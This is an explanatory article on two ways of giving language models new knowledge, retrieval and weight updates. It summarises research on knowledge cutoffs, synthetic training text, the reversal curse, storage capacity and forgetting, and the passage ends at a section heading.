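# Retrieval or weight updates: two ways to give a language model new knowledge, and where retrieval fails

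## Two places to keep new information

A language model continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The context is the text the model receives as input for one answer or session, such as instructions, earlier messages and documents. People can therefore give a trained model new information by adding it to the context, usually after searching a collection of documents for it, or by training the model further to change its weights.

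### Why a trained model is out of date

During training, a model processes enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each actual next token a little more probable. The weights come to hold information about facts that recur in the text, but they gain no more once training stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page gives 30 April 2026 as that model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, so its knowledge was about two months out of date by then.

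Tests show a clear knowledge cutoff in some models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. On later events its scores fell, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. Other models have less distinct cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4's scores, for example, dropped a step after February 2023 and collapsed only after December 2024. *Dated Data* (2024) offers a partial explanation: a model's effective cutoff differs from one source to another, because web crawls from a given date contain a good deal of older material.

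A model's answer may not show that its information is out of date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers called for action, its answer used older, less strict American thresholds and expressed no doubt. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024.

Take an invented case, a payments library named Lark. Up to version 3, Lark expressed amounts in dollars, so a lunch cost 12.50. According to a note in the release documents, since version 4 amounts are integer cents, and the same lunch costs 1250. The model finished training before version 4 came out. Now three requests arrive:

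- Question A: which unit does Lark 4 use?
- Question B: why is a customer's total a hundred times too high?
- Task C: write a new module that reports each shop's daily sales. It must combine the cents rule with another about time zones, because Lark records payments in universal time while a shop's day ends at its own midnight.

### One formula, two routes

The model's output can be written as a probability, with C for the context:

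p(answer | question, C; weights)

This is the probability that a model with these weights assigns to an answer, given the question and C. (For an answer of many tokens, it is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.) Retrieval changes C but not the weights. With the Lark note in C, "integer cents" becomes a very probable answer to question A. Training changes the weights so that the same answer becomes probable even when C is empty. Answering from the weights alone is called closed-book answering.

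Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, sort the field by this test. They count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as changes to the weights, and prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs and scratchpads as changes to C. In their account, the two differ in persistence, because a change to the weights stays, while a model that depended on a note is back where it started once the note is removed. They add the caveat that a model with fixed weights can still reason from a rule in its context or apply it to a new case.

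Many developers have no choice of route. OpenAI does not support fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so its customers can change only C.

C has a size limit, though it is now large. GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million for each of its latest models. A small collection can go into the prompt whole, with no search. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a September 2024 guide for developers, recommended this for collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Today's context windows hold five times that, but many collections are far larger, and a million-token prompt costs about $20 each time at OpenAI's list prices, before any discount for reusing the same text.

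### Retrieval step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching an external store and adding the results to the model's context before it answers. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question.

First, a program splits the documents into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used chunks of 1,000 tokens, each sharing 300 with its neighbour, which makes it more likely that a passage appears whole in at least one chunk. Splitting still loses information. For example, a chunk that reads "amounts are now integer cents" is of little use if the heading "Version 4" is in the previous chunk. Anthropic's remedy is to have a model write a sentence or two on where each chunk comes from and add that text to the start of the chunk.

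Next comes the index, of which there are two main kinds. A keyword index records which words occur in which chunks. The standard scoring formula, BM25, gives a chunk credit for each word it shares with the query. Rare words earn more than common ones, repetitions of a word add less and less, and the formula corrects for the chunk's length. The other kind of index stores an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that a separate model computes in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At question time that model turns the query into a list as well, and the score is usually the inner product of the two:

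score(chunk, query) = d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + … + dₙqₙ

Embeddings can match a question to a passage that shares none of its words, but they are weaker on exact strings. In Anthropic's example, a search for "Error code TS-999" may bring up text about error codes in general and miss the one page on TS-999, which BM25 would find. Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this hybrid a robust default in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, because the two methods fail in different cases.

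The search returns the k best-scoring chunks, called the top k. A second model, a re-ranker, may then reorder them. The search is fast but crude because the embedding model processed each chunk before the query existed. A re-ranker scores the query and one chunk together, which is slower, so it handles only a shortlist. Yang and colleagues used a re-ranker to cut 20 chunks to 4, and Anthropic used one to cut 150 to 20.

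Anthropic tested these refinements by measuring the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20 (one minus recall at 20), averaged over code, fiction and scientific papers. Embeddings alone missed 5.7%. The added explanations reduced this to 3.7%, adding BM25 reduced it to 2.9%, and adding re-ranking as well reduced it to 1.9%.

Finally, the system puts the remaining chunks into the prompt with the question, and the model answers. Yang and colleagues also instructed the model to use only the supplied text, but other systems let it use the knowledge in its weights too.

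In newer systems the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Some of these systems don't use an index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) cites coding agents that navigate a project with ordinary command-line file search. The formula still applies to all these systems, because they all change C.

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They called the weights of their model, BART, its "parametric memory", and an index of 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia its "non-parametric memory". For a question x and a possible answer y, their system took the top k chunks z and computed

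p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

so each chunk contributed to the answer in proportion to how relevant the retriever rated it. (Systems today mostly skip the sum and paste all the chunks into one prompt.)

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" presents the index as a supplement to what the weights already hold, and some of its results show the two working together. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a retrieved document led it to the first token of the title "The Sun Also Rises". The documents hardly affected the rest of the title, which BART, the system's language model, could complete without them. On one set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer.

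The same paper shows that swapping the index in an external store can update a system's answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With an index from the matching year, it answered 70% of the questions correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the other year's index, it answered 12% and 4% correctly.

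### Ways to change the weights

A weight update is any further training or direct edit that changes the model's weights or a lasting add-on to them. The methods differ in what they train on and how many parameters they change.

Continued pretraining repeats the original exercise on new raw text, for instance the complete Lark manual. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the loss

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

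which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the purpose as adapting a model to new domains, languages or periods without starting over. The main risk, according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on something new. Mixing some of the old training text in with the new is a common precaution.

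Supervised fine-tuning trains on pairs of an input and the desired output, such as several hundred questions about Lark with correct answers. The loss has the same form, but it usually counts only the tokens of the answer. *StatLLaMA* (2026) argues that continued pretraining lays the foundation of knowledge and fine-tuning determines how well the model applies it. That division is probably too sharp, since question-and-answer pairs also contain facts. Yang and colleagues warn that after supervised fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether a model has gained new knowledge or just practised the format of the test.

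Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit how many numbers training has to adjust. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3, choosing r = 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of the 151 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. The file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can swap one adapter for another or permanently add BA to W₀. LoRA works with either kind of training above, and Yang and colleagues used it for both.

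Knowledge editing changes chosen weights directly, without training text, so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. Xu and colleagues cite the methods ROME, which traced factual associations to particular layers, and MEMIT, which edited thousands of facts.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a test or grader scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The model doesn't need example answers to imitate. For Lark, the score might be whether the code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can also support retrieval. Tang and colleagues describe Search-R1, which uses it to teach a model to alternate between reasoning and searching. This training stores the search behaviour in the weights, while the facts stay outside the model.

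Some systems combine retrieval with weight updates. P-RAG, also covered in the same review, trains a small weight change for every document in advance. When a question arrives, it retrieves the change for the best-matching document and merges it into the model. This requires access to the weights and a lot of storage.

### Facts, documents, rules and skills

"New knowledge" covers at least four things. A single fact is something a reader can look up and repeat, like the unit in Lark 4. A body of documents might be the whole manual with its release notes and old support tickets, and any one question needs only a small part of it. A rule, such as dividing by a hundred whenever an amount passes from Lark 4 to a program that counts in dollars, applies to cases that nobody has listed. A skill, such as writing payment code that works, draws on many rules at once, some of which no one has written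 down.

Each kind of information can go in either place. The same page of the Lark manual, for example, can go into an index or into a training run. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, note that people tend to internalise reasoning skills and to rely on books, notes and search engines for facts, though they offer this as motivation and did not test it. Xu and colleagues would keep raw records of experience in an external store, allow skills in either place, and put into the weights any rules that must hold without supporting text.

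The same sentence can be a fact for one request and a rule for another. For question A, the note about cents is a fact. A search for "Lark 4 unit" should find it, and the model only has to repeat it. Retrieval generally does well on requests like this. For question B, the same note is a rule. The person asking sees $1,250 on an invoice for a lunch and mentions neither cents nor version 4, so someone or something has to work out that a program is reading 1250 cents as dollars. In task C, the programmer asks for a daily sales report and may not mention units or time zones, but the code is wrong if either rule is missing.

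## What it takes to write a fact into the weights

Suppose a developer trains a model on the Lark release note until it can recite the sentence about integer cents word for word. Although the text is now in the weights, the model may still get question A wrong, which puts the same fact in other words. Experiments since 2023 have measured how large this gap between reciting a fact and answering questions about it can be, and what kind of training text closes it.

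### Memorised but out of reach

An ordinary model is a poor subject for such a test because nobody can tell whether its training text already included the question. In part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, always in that order, and stated their name only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model with GPT-2's design (124 million weights) only on these biographies, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

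By then the model had nearly memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of a fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name in the text, but got only 33% of those right. A model with 682 million weights failed in the same way after 1,350 passes. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, helped only slightly.

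Giving each person five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, did raise the score, to 96.6%. Five biographies with different wording but the same sentence order gave 41%, and five that only shuffled the same six sentences gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that read a fact from the model's internal activity while leaving the model almost unchanged. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned something closer to "whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta" than a link between the person and the employer, so a question that gives only a name lacks the details the model needs to recall the employer. In the model trained on five varied biographies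 per person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the first of them appeared in the text. This is probably because the order of the facts kept changing, which made the previous sentence an unreliable cue, while the name appeared in every version.

Rewording only some of the facts, or including questions about some of them, can also work. When the first training run included the questions about half of the people alongside the single biographies, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others. In another variant, the score on people with one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8% after the researchers added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The results are mildly encouraging for Lark. A model trained on varied descriptions of hundreds of software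 libraries may need fewer rewordings of one release note than a model trained from scratch, as long as the note resembles those descriptions.

### Facts that work in one direction

Even after training on many paraphrases of a fact, a model can still fail to recall it in the reverse direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each, all putting the description before the name. The largest GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts stated with the name first, it was right 50% of the time in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In those reverse tests, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random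 one. The researchers also tried other model sizes, a much larger dataset, a question-and-answer format and extra facts stated in both orders, but none of these helped.

The training loss makes this less surprising. It depends only on how probable each token is after the ones before it, so training on a sentence of the form "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The loss has no term for the probability of A after B, so nothing forces that probability to change. Two later papers fit this account. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversals.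 But training a model to use the text on both sides of a word does not always help. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model to fill in masked words, it mostly failed to answer questions about the biographies.

The reversal curse probably affects real facts too. In 2023, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. The same model easily reversed statements in its context.

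Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made that comparison systematic in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a training set or placed the set in its context, so that the model could pick up facts, patterns or rules without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context, because the sets were repetitive and long contexts caused interference. On the celebrity data of Berglund and colleagues, in-context learning scored near the maximum and fine-tuning near zero. Fine-tuning did worse than guessing on this multiple-choice test because the model always preferred the names that had been answers during its training, whatever the question.

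On other tests the gap was smaller. Some used nonsense words so that knowledge from pretraining couldn't help. For example, the model was given "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" and had to pick "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning beat chance here, but in-context learning did much better. The richest test used a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced their names with invented ones, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. (A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can get to "eagles are a type of bird" by association.) In-context learning was still moderately better overall, but hardly better than fine-tuning when the only fact the articles gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

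To fix this, Lampinen and colleagues propose having a model draw the inferences before training. First they prompt it to rephrase and reverse each sentence. Then they put the whole training set into its context, pick one document and prompt the model to write out what follows from that document combined with the others. They add all of this output to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did far better than fine-tuning on the original, and in many cases better than in-context learning. The added text contains no outside information, but it lets the model train on conclusions that it could otherwise reach only with the facts in its context. The method takes more computing.

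Question B shows why this helps. The release note gives the cause, that version 4 expresses amounts in cents, but the customer starts from the effect, a $1,250 lunch. A model fine-tuned on the note alone may never connect the two. With the note in context, though, a model can write "if a Lark 4 total looks a hundred times too high, some program is probably reading cents as dollars", and a later model can train on that sentence.

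### Turning a small corpus into a large one

Company manuals and records usually state a fact once or twice. Three methods use a language model to turn such a corpus into text that a model can learn from.

The most systematic is EntiGraph, from Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. Their corpus was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each document, they prompted GPT-4 Turbo to list the important entities, such as people, places and concepts. Then, with the document in context, they prompted it to explain how pairs and groups of three entities were related. In the Lark manual, one pair might be "refund" and "integer cents", and the resulting text could explain that a refund of $12.50 is entered as 1250, even if no page of the manual mentions that case. The process produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the size of the original corpus.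 They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B for two passes over this text, mixed with some general text to limit forgetting.

The model answered 4,609 four-option questions about the books without access to the text. Training on EntiGraph text raised its score from 39.5% to 56.2%, with each doubling of the amount of text adding about the same number of points. Training on the books themselves lowered the score. Plain paraphrases raised it, but so much more slowly than EntiGraph text that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

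It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no information. Yang, Band and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model, in which training only memorises and never infers. If a book links A to B on one page and B to C on another, training on the book stores those two links but not the link from A to C. Each generated text picks two entities and writes out the links that follow from the path between them. If a particular link has probability a of appearing in any one text, the chance that it has appeared at least once after t texts is

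1 − (1 − a)^t

which climbs quickly and then flattens. Some links are much likelier to come up than others, so the total is a mixture of fast and slow curves. It ends at a ceiling, which is everything that someone could deduce from the original books. A curve of this form closely fits the measured scores, though only up to 455 million tokens, so the ceiling itself is a prediction.

EntiGraph applies one recipe to every document. In Active Reading, from Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, the model chooses the recipe. Given a document, it first proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or making up a quiz. Then it carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text. A variant tells the model what kind of test is coming, and it begins by imagining the questions.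 The researchers compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each method and mixing in 10% ordinary pretraining text. SimpleWikiQA consists of 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench asks about companies' financial filings. The closed-book scores were:

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% | 6.0% |
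| The documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3% | 25.2% |

In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered the most answers of any method, but the model learned less from them than from Active Reading. Active Reading's advantage therefore doesn't come from stating more of the answers. Its texts did differ more from one another, which agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found on the biographies. Using a stronger model to write the texts didn't help either. The 8B model scored 62.3% after training on text from a 70B model and 66.3% after training on its own.

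*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that also trains the model to write better study material for itself. In the inner loop, the model (Qwen2.5-7B) reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit through a LoRA update, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the system keeps the one for each passage that led to the best answers. The model then trains to write more self-edits like those, and two rounds of this outer loop were enough.

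The original model answered 32.7% of the questions about new passages. Training on one bare passage at a time raised that to only 33.5%. Adding implications written by the untrained model raised it to 39.7%, compared with 46.3% for implications from GPT-4.1 and 47.0% for SEAL's own. When a single training run covered 200 passages, SEAL's text gave 43.8% and GPT-4.1's gave 39.4%. Zweiger and colleagues suspect that with more passages, the updates interfere with one another.

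SEAL takes a lot of compute, because scoring a single self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs questions and answers for every passage it trains on, and most documents don't come with them.

### How much the weights can hold

Perhaps the weights run out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much they can hold by using more invented biographies, whose information content is easy to count. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The birth city (200 options) adds 7.6 bits, the university (300) 8.2, the major (100) 6.6 and the employer (263) 8.0. The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. The total is about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million people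 and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored.

The answer was about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of the model's size and shape, provided that each fact came up about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures it was about 1 bit. For a model with 8 billion weights:

8,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

This is enough for some 340 million biographies at 47 bits each, not counting the names. If the model sees each fact 100 times in training, the total halves to 1 gigabyte. Compressing each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, or 5.6 billion bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 2-bit figure with a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight, which would give the same model a capacity of 28.8 billion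 bits.

A single manual would take up very little of this capacity. Suppose the Lark manual runs to 200,000 tokens and the model stores it without compression, at 17 bits per token (enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 131,000). The manual would then need 3.4 million bits, about 0.02% of the 16 billion. The number of exposures is a bigger constraint than capacity. Training twice on EntiGraph's 350-fold expansion is comparable to the 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li needed, although the expansion surely covers some facts far more often than others.

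The surrounding training text also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. When each useful passage began with a special marker, similar to a web page's domain name, the model learned on its own to prioritize storing that text, and the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold.

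These figures come from models trained from scratch on clean, artificial facts. By the 2-bit estimate, a 7-billion-weight model could store everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a far more pessimistic calculation by Lu and colleagues, in which a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database.

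The closest thing to a practical test is WikiExpert, an 8-billion-weight model that Lin, Berges and colleagues trained with Active Reading on all of Wikipedia. They turned 6 million articles into a trillion tokens, added a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained on the mixture four times. The score on SimpleQA, the larger question set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. This beat Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights (17.1%) and nearly equalled DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion (24.9%). The result is impressive for a small model, but more than three-quarters of the answers were still wrong, so a model may fail to recall a fact even when it has the theoretical capacity to store it.

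The main difficulty was training on a broader set of documents. The documents behind SimpleWikiQA are about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and adding 4 or 16 times as many other documents sharply lowered the score on the original questions. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and using a much larger share of ordinary pretraining text recovered most of the loss. The ordinary text protected the old facts, but it also helped the model learn the new ones, and it isn't clear why.

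### New facts and false answers

Training on new facts may also make a model hallucinate more, that is, produce more statements that are fluent but false. Lampinen and colleagues cite *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, as evidence of this, as do Lin, Berges and colleagues.

Later results suggest that the form of the training text makes a large difference. Yang, Band and colleagues asked models to summarise the books in their corpus from only the title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into claims and checked them against the book. As the requested summaries got longer, the model trained on the raw books added false claims and hardly any important true ones. The model trained on EntiGraph text added important true claims with only a small rise in false ones, reaching about the level of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test covered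 only claims about the new material, so it doesn't show whether the training made the model less reliable on other subjects.

An intermediate version of WikiExpert made this kind of error. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it answered Geoffrey Hinton, who appears in the same document but won the award in a different year. The model had kept the connection between the award and its winners but lost the one between the winner and the year, and a user could not tell from the answer alone that it was wrong.

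### What an update overwrites

Each fact shares its weights with many others. A training step on the Lark note moves the weights in a direction that makes the note more probable, and the loss has no term for preserving the model's existing abilities. After enough steps, older abilities decay, which is the catastrophic forgetting mentioned earlier.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much existing knowledge a model can lose when it is trained on new facts. They trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each training batch with paraphrases of one fact. Its score on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% after LoRA. Removing the LoRA adapter restores the old model, but while the adapter is in place,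 it also affects answers to unrelated questions.

Mixing in old training text, known as replay, has a drawback. The more a model has learned, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue, the more it has to rehearse. They limit the number of weights that change instead. Their model has a memory layer, a table of a million slots that replaces part of one ordinary layer in the middle of the network. For each token the model reads only 128 of the slots. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would do wide damage. The method therefore scores every slot i on each batch of new text:

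score(i) = (share of this batch's reads that go to i) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

Here N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the paper) and nᵢ is how many of those batches read slot i. The score is high for slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely reads, much as BM25 gives rare words more weight. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on Natural Questions dropped by only 11%.

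Part of that advantage came from the sparse method's simpler optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, but the method still forgot less than its rivals when all of them used the same one. It also needs memory layers, which few existing models have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already finished pretraining. These models also learned new trivia with minimal forgetting, whereas with full fine-tuning they learned little and did much worse on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation on a larger scale, keeping the original weights as one "expert" and writing 341 million tokens of news into another.

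Self-distillation needs no new architecture. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher is the model with a worked example in its context, and the student is the same model without the example. For each question, the student writes an answer, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, token by token. In the notation used earlier, it reduces the distance between

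p(answer | question; weights) and p(answer | question, C; weights)

so that the weights come to do what the context C did. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate someone else's text, however unlike its own. Here the model trains on answers that it already tends to write, and the corrections are smaller.

In a test on tool use, for example, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct tool call for 42% of requests by itself and for 100% with a worked example in its context, so the model with the example could serve as a teacher. Its outputs were fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68 nats (a unit for the distance between two sets of probabilities). After ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, the model's divergence from the original was 1.26 nats.

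Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, the score on each skill fell once training on the next one began. With self-distillation, the model learned all three and kept them. Self-distillation also worked better than supervised fine-tuning for teaching new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. It depends on the model being good at in-context learning, because the student can't learn from an example that the teacher is unable to use.

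*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference. It treats reasoning as a path through a graph and proves that, in this setting, continued supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero wherever they conflict with the new task. Self-distillation changes only a small part of the graph and preserves the old paths.

Even so, there is still a tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues found that settings which let a model learn more generally made it forget more too. Their sparse method reduced the forgetting that came with a given amount of learning, but did not remove the tradeoff. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original form of self-distillation moves the student all the way to the teacher at every token, and proposes a version in which the trainer decides how far to move it. SEAL has no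 such protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated its weights on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages grew steadily worse.

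## The same facts by both routes: what comparisons found

To compare retrieval and training fairly, researchers give the same model the same documents by each method and ask it the same questions. In the first such experiments, retrieval did much better. Since then, methods that train on far more text have matched retrieval on several tests and beaten it on a few.

### The early result in favour of retrieval

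*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) tested Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, each with about 7 billion weights. Some questions came from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, and covered anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, subjects already in the models' pretraining data. Another 910 four-option questions covered events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Wikipedia articles were the source text for both sets of questions. To update the weights, the researchers continued pretraining on the articles for at most five passes. For retrieval, an embedding search added up to five passages to the prompt.

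On the exam subjects, retrieval beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, though never by more than 11 points. On the new events, the gap was much larger. Mistral scored 48.1% with neither, 50.4% after training and 87.5% with retrieval. Training lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, which is worse than guessing.

But this was a weak form of training, because the first runs used the articles without any rewording. When the researchers added ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage, Mistral reached 58.8% and Llama 2 reached 39.2%, and accuracy kept rising with the number of paraphrases for all three models. They concluded that a model has to be trained on a fact in many forms to learn it, which fits the experiments with invented biographies. Even ten paraphrases per passage is a small expansion compared with EntiGraph's 350-fold one.

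The test also favored retrieval. GPT-4 wrote each question about current events from a single passage in the index, so the search had only one passage to find. On the exam subjects, the published retrieval scores are the best from five settings for how many passages to retrieve. The choice of setting changed some scores by as much as 10 points, and no single setting was best throughout. These problems probably don't explain the 37-point gap on new events, but they make the experiment a poor guide to what training can achieve.

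### New events and multi-hop questions

Yang and colleagues compared the two routes on multi-hop questions, which require two or more separate pieces of information. They used Mistral, Llama 2 and an instruction-tuned Llama 2, again with 7 billion weights each. One test, QASC, has eight-option science questions and a corpus of 17 million sentences to learn from or search. For the other, the researchers built more than 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. They also tested supervised fine-tuning, which Ovadia and colleagues had left out.

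The scores on new events from both studies were:

| Test and model | No help | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 events, Mistral | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | not tested |
| 2023 events, Llama 2 | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | not tested |
| 2024 events, Mistral | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| 2024 events, Llama 2 | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
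| 2024 events, Llama 2 (instruction-tuned) | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Retrieval more than doubled every model's score on the 2024 events, while continued pretraining added only 4 to 7 points. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest on both the 2024 events and QASC, with 78% to 87% on QASC.

The last column doesn't establish that storing facts in the weights works better, because the trained model had practice that the other versions lacked. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrote questions about the same short passages. The model trained on DeepSeek's questions and was tested on GPT-4's, so it had already practised on the same events, and perhaps on some of the same facts. It also gained a new output layer trained to choose among four options, whereas the unaided Mistral scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The trained model may also have learned what right answers tend to look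 like in machine-written questions. A control model trained on questions about other events would have separated these effects from learning the facts, but the study didn't include one.

Continued pretraining had little chance of working well. It used the raw text with no rewording and trained only small LoRA add-ons to two of the matrices in each attention layer. The paper also describes splitting the training text into chunks of 1,000 tokens and cutting each training sequence off at 300 tokens. If both settings applied, most of the text was left out of training.

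The multi-hop label can also mislead, because each question about 2024 came from one 200-token passage. A single search result could therefore contain everything needed to answer it. That is much easier for retrieval than a question that requires facts from different documents.

### With far more training text

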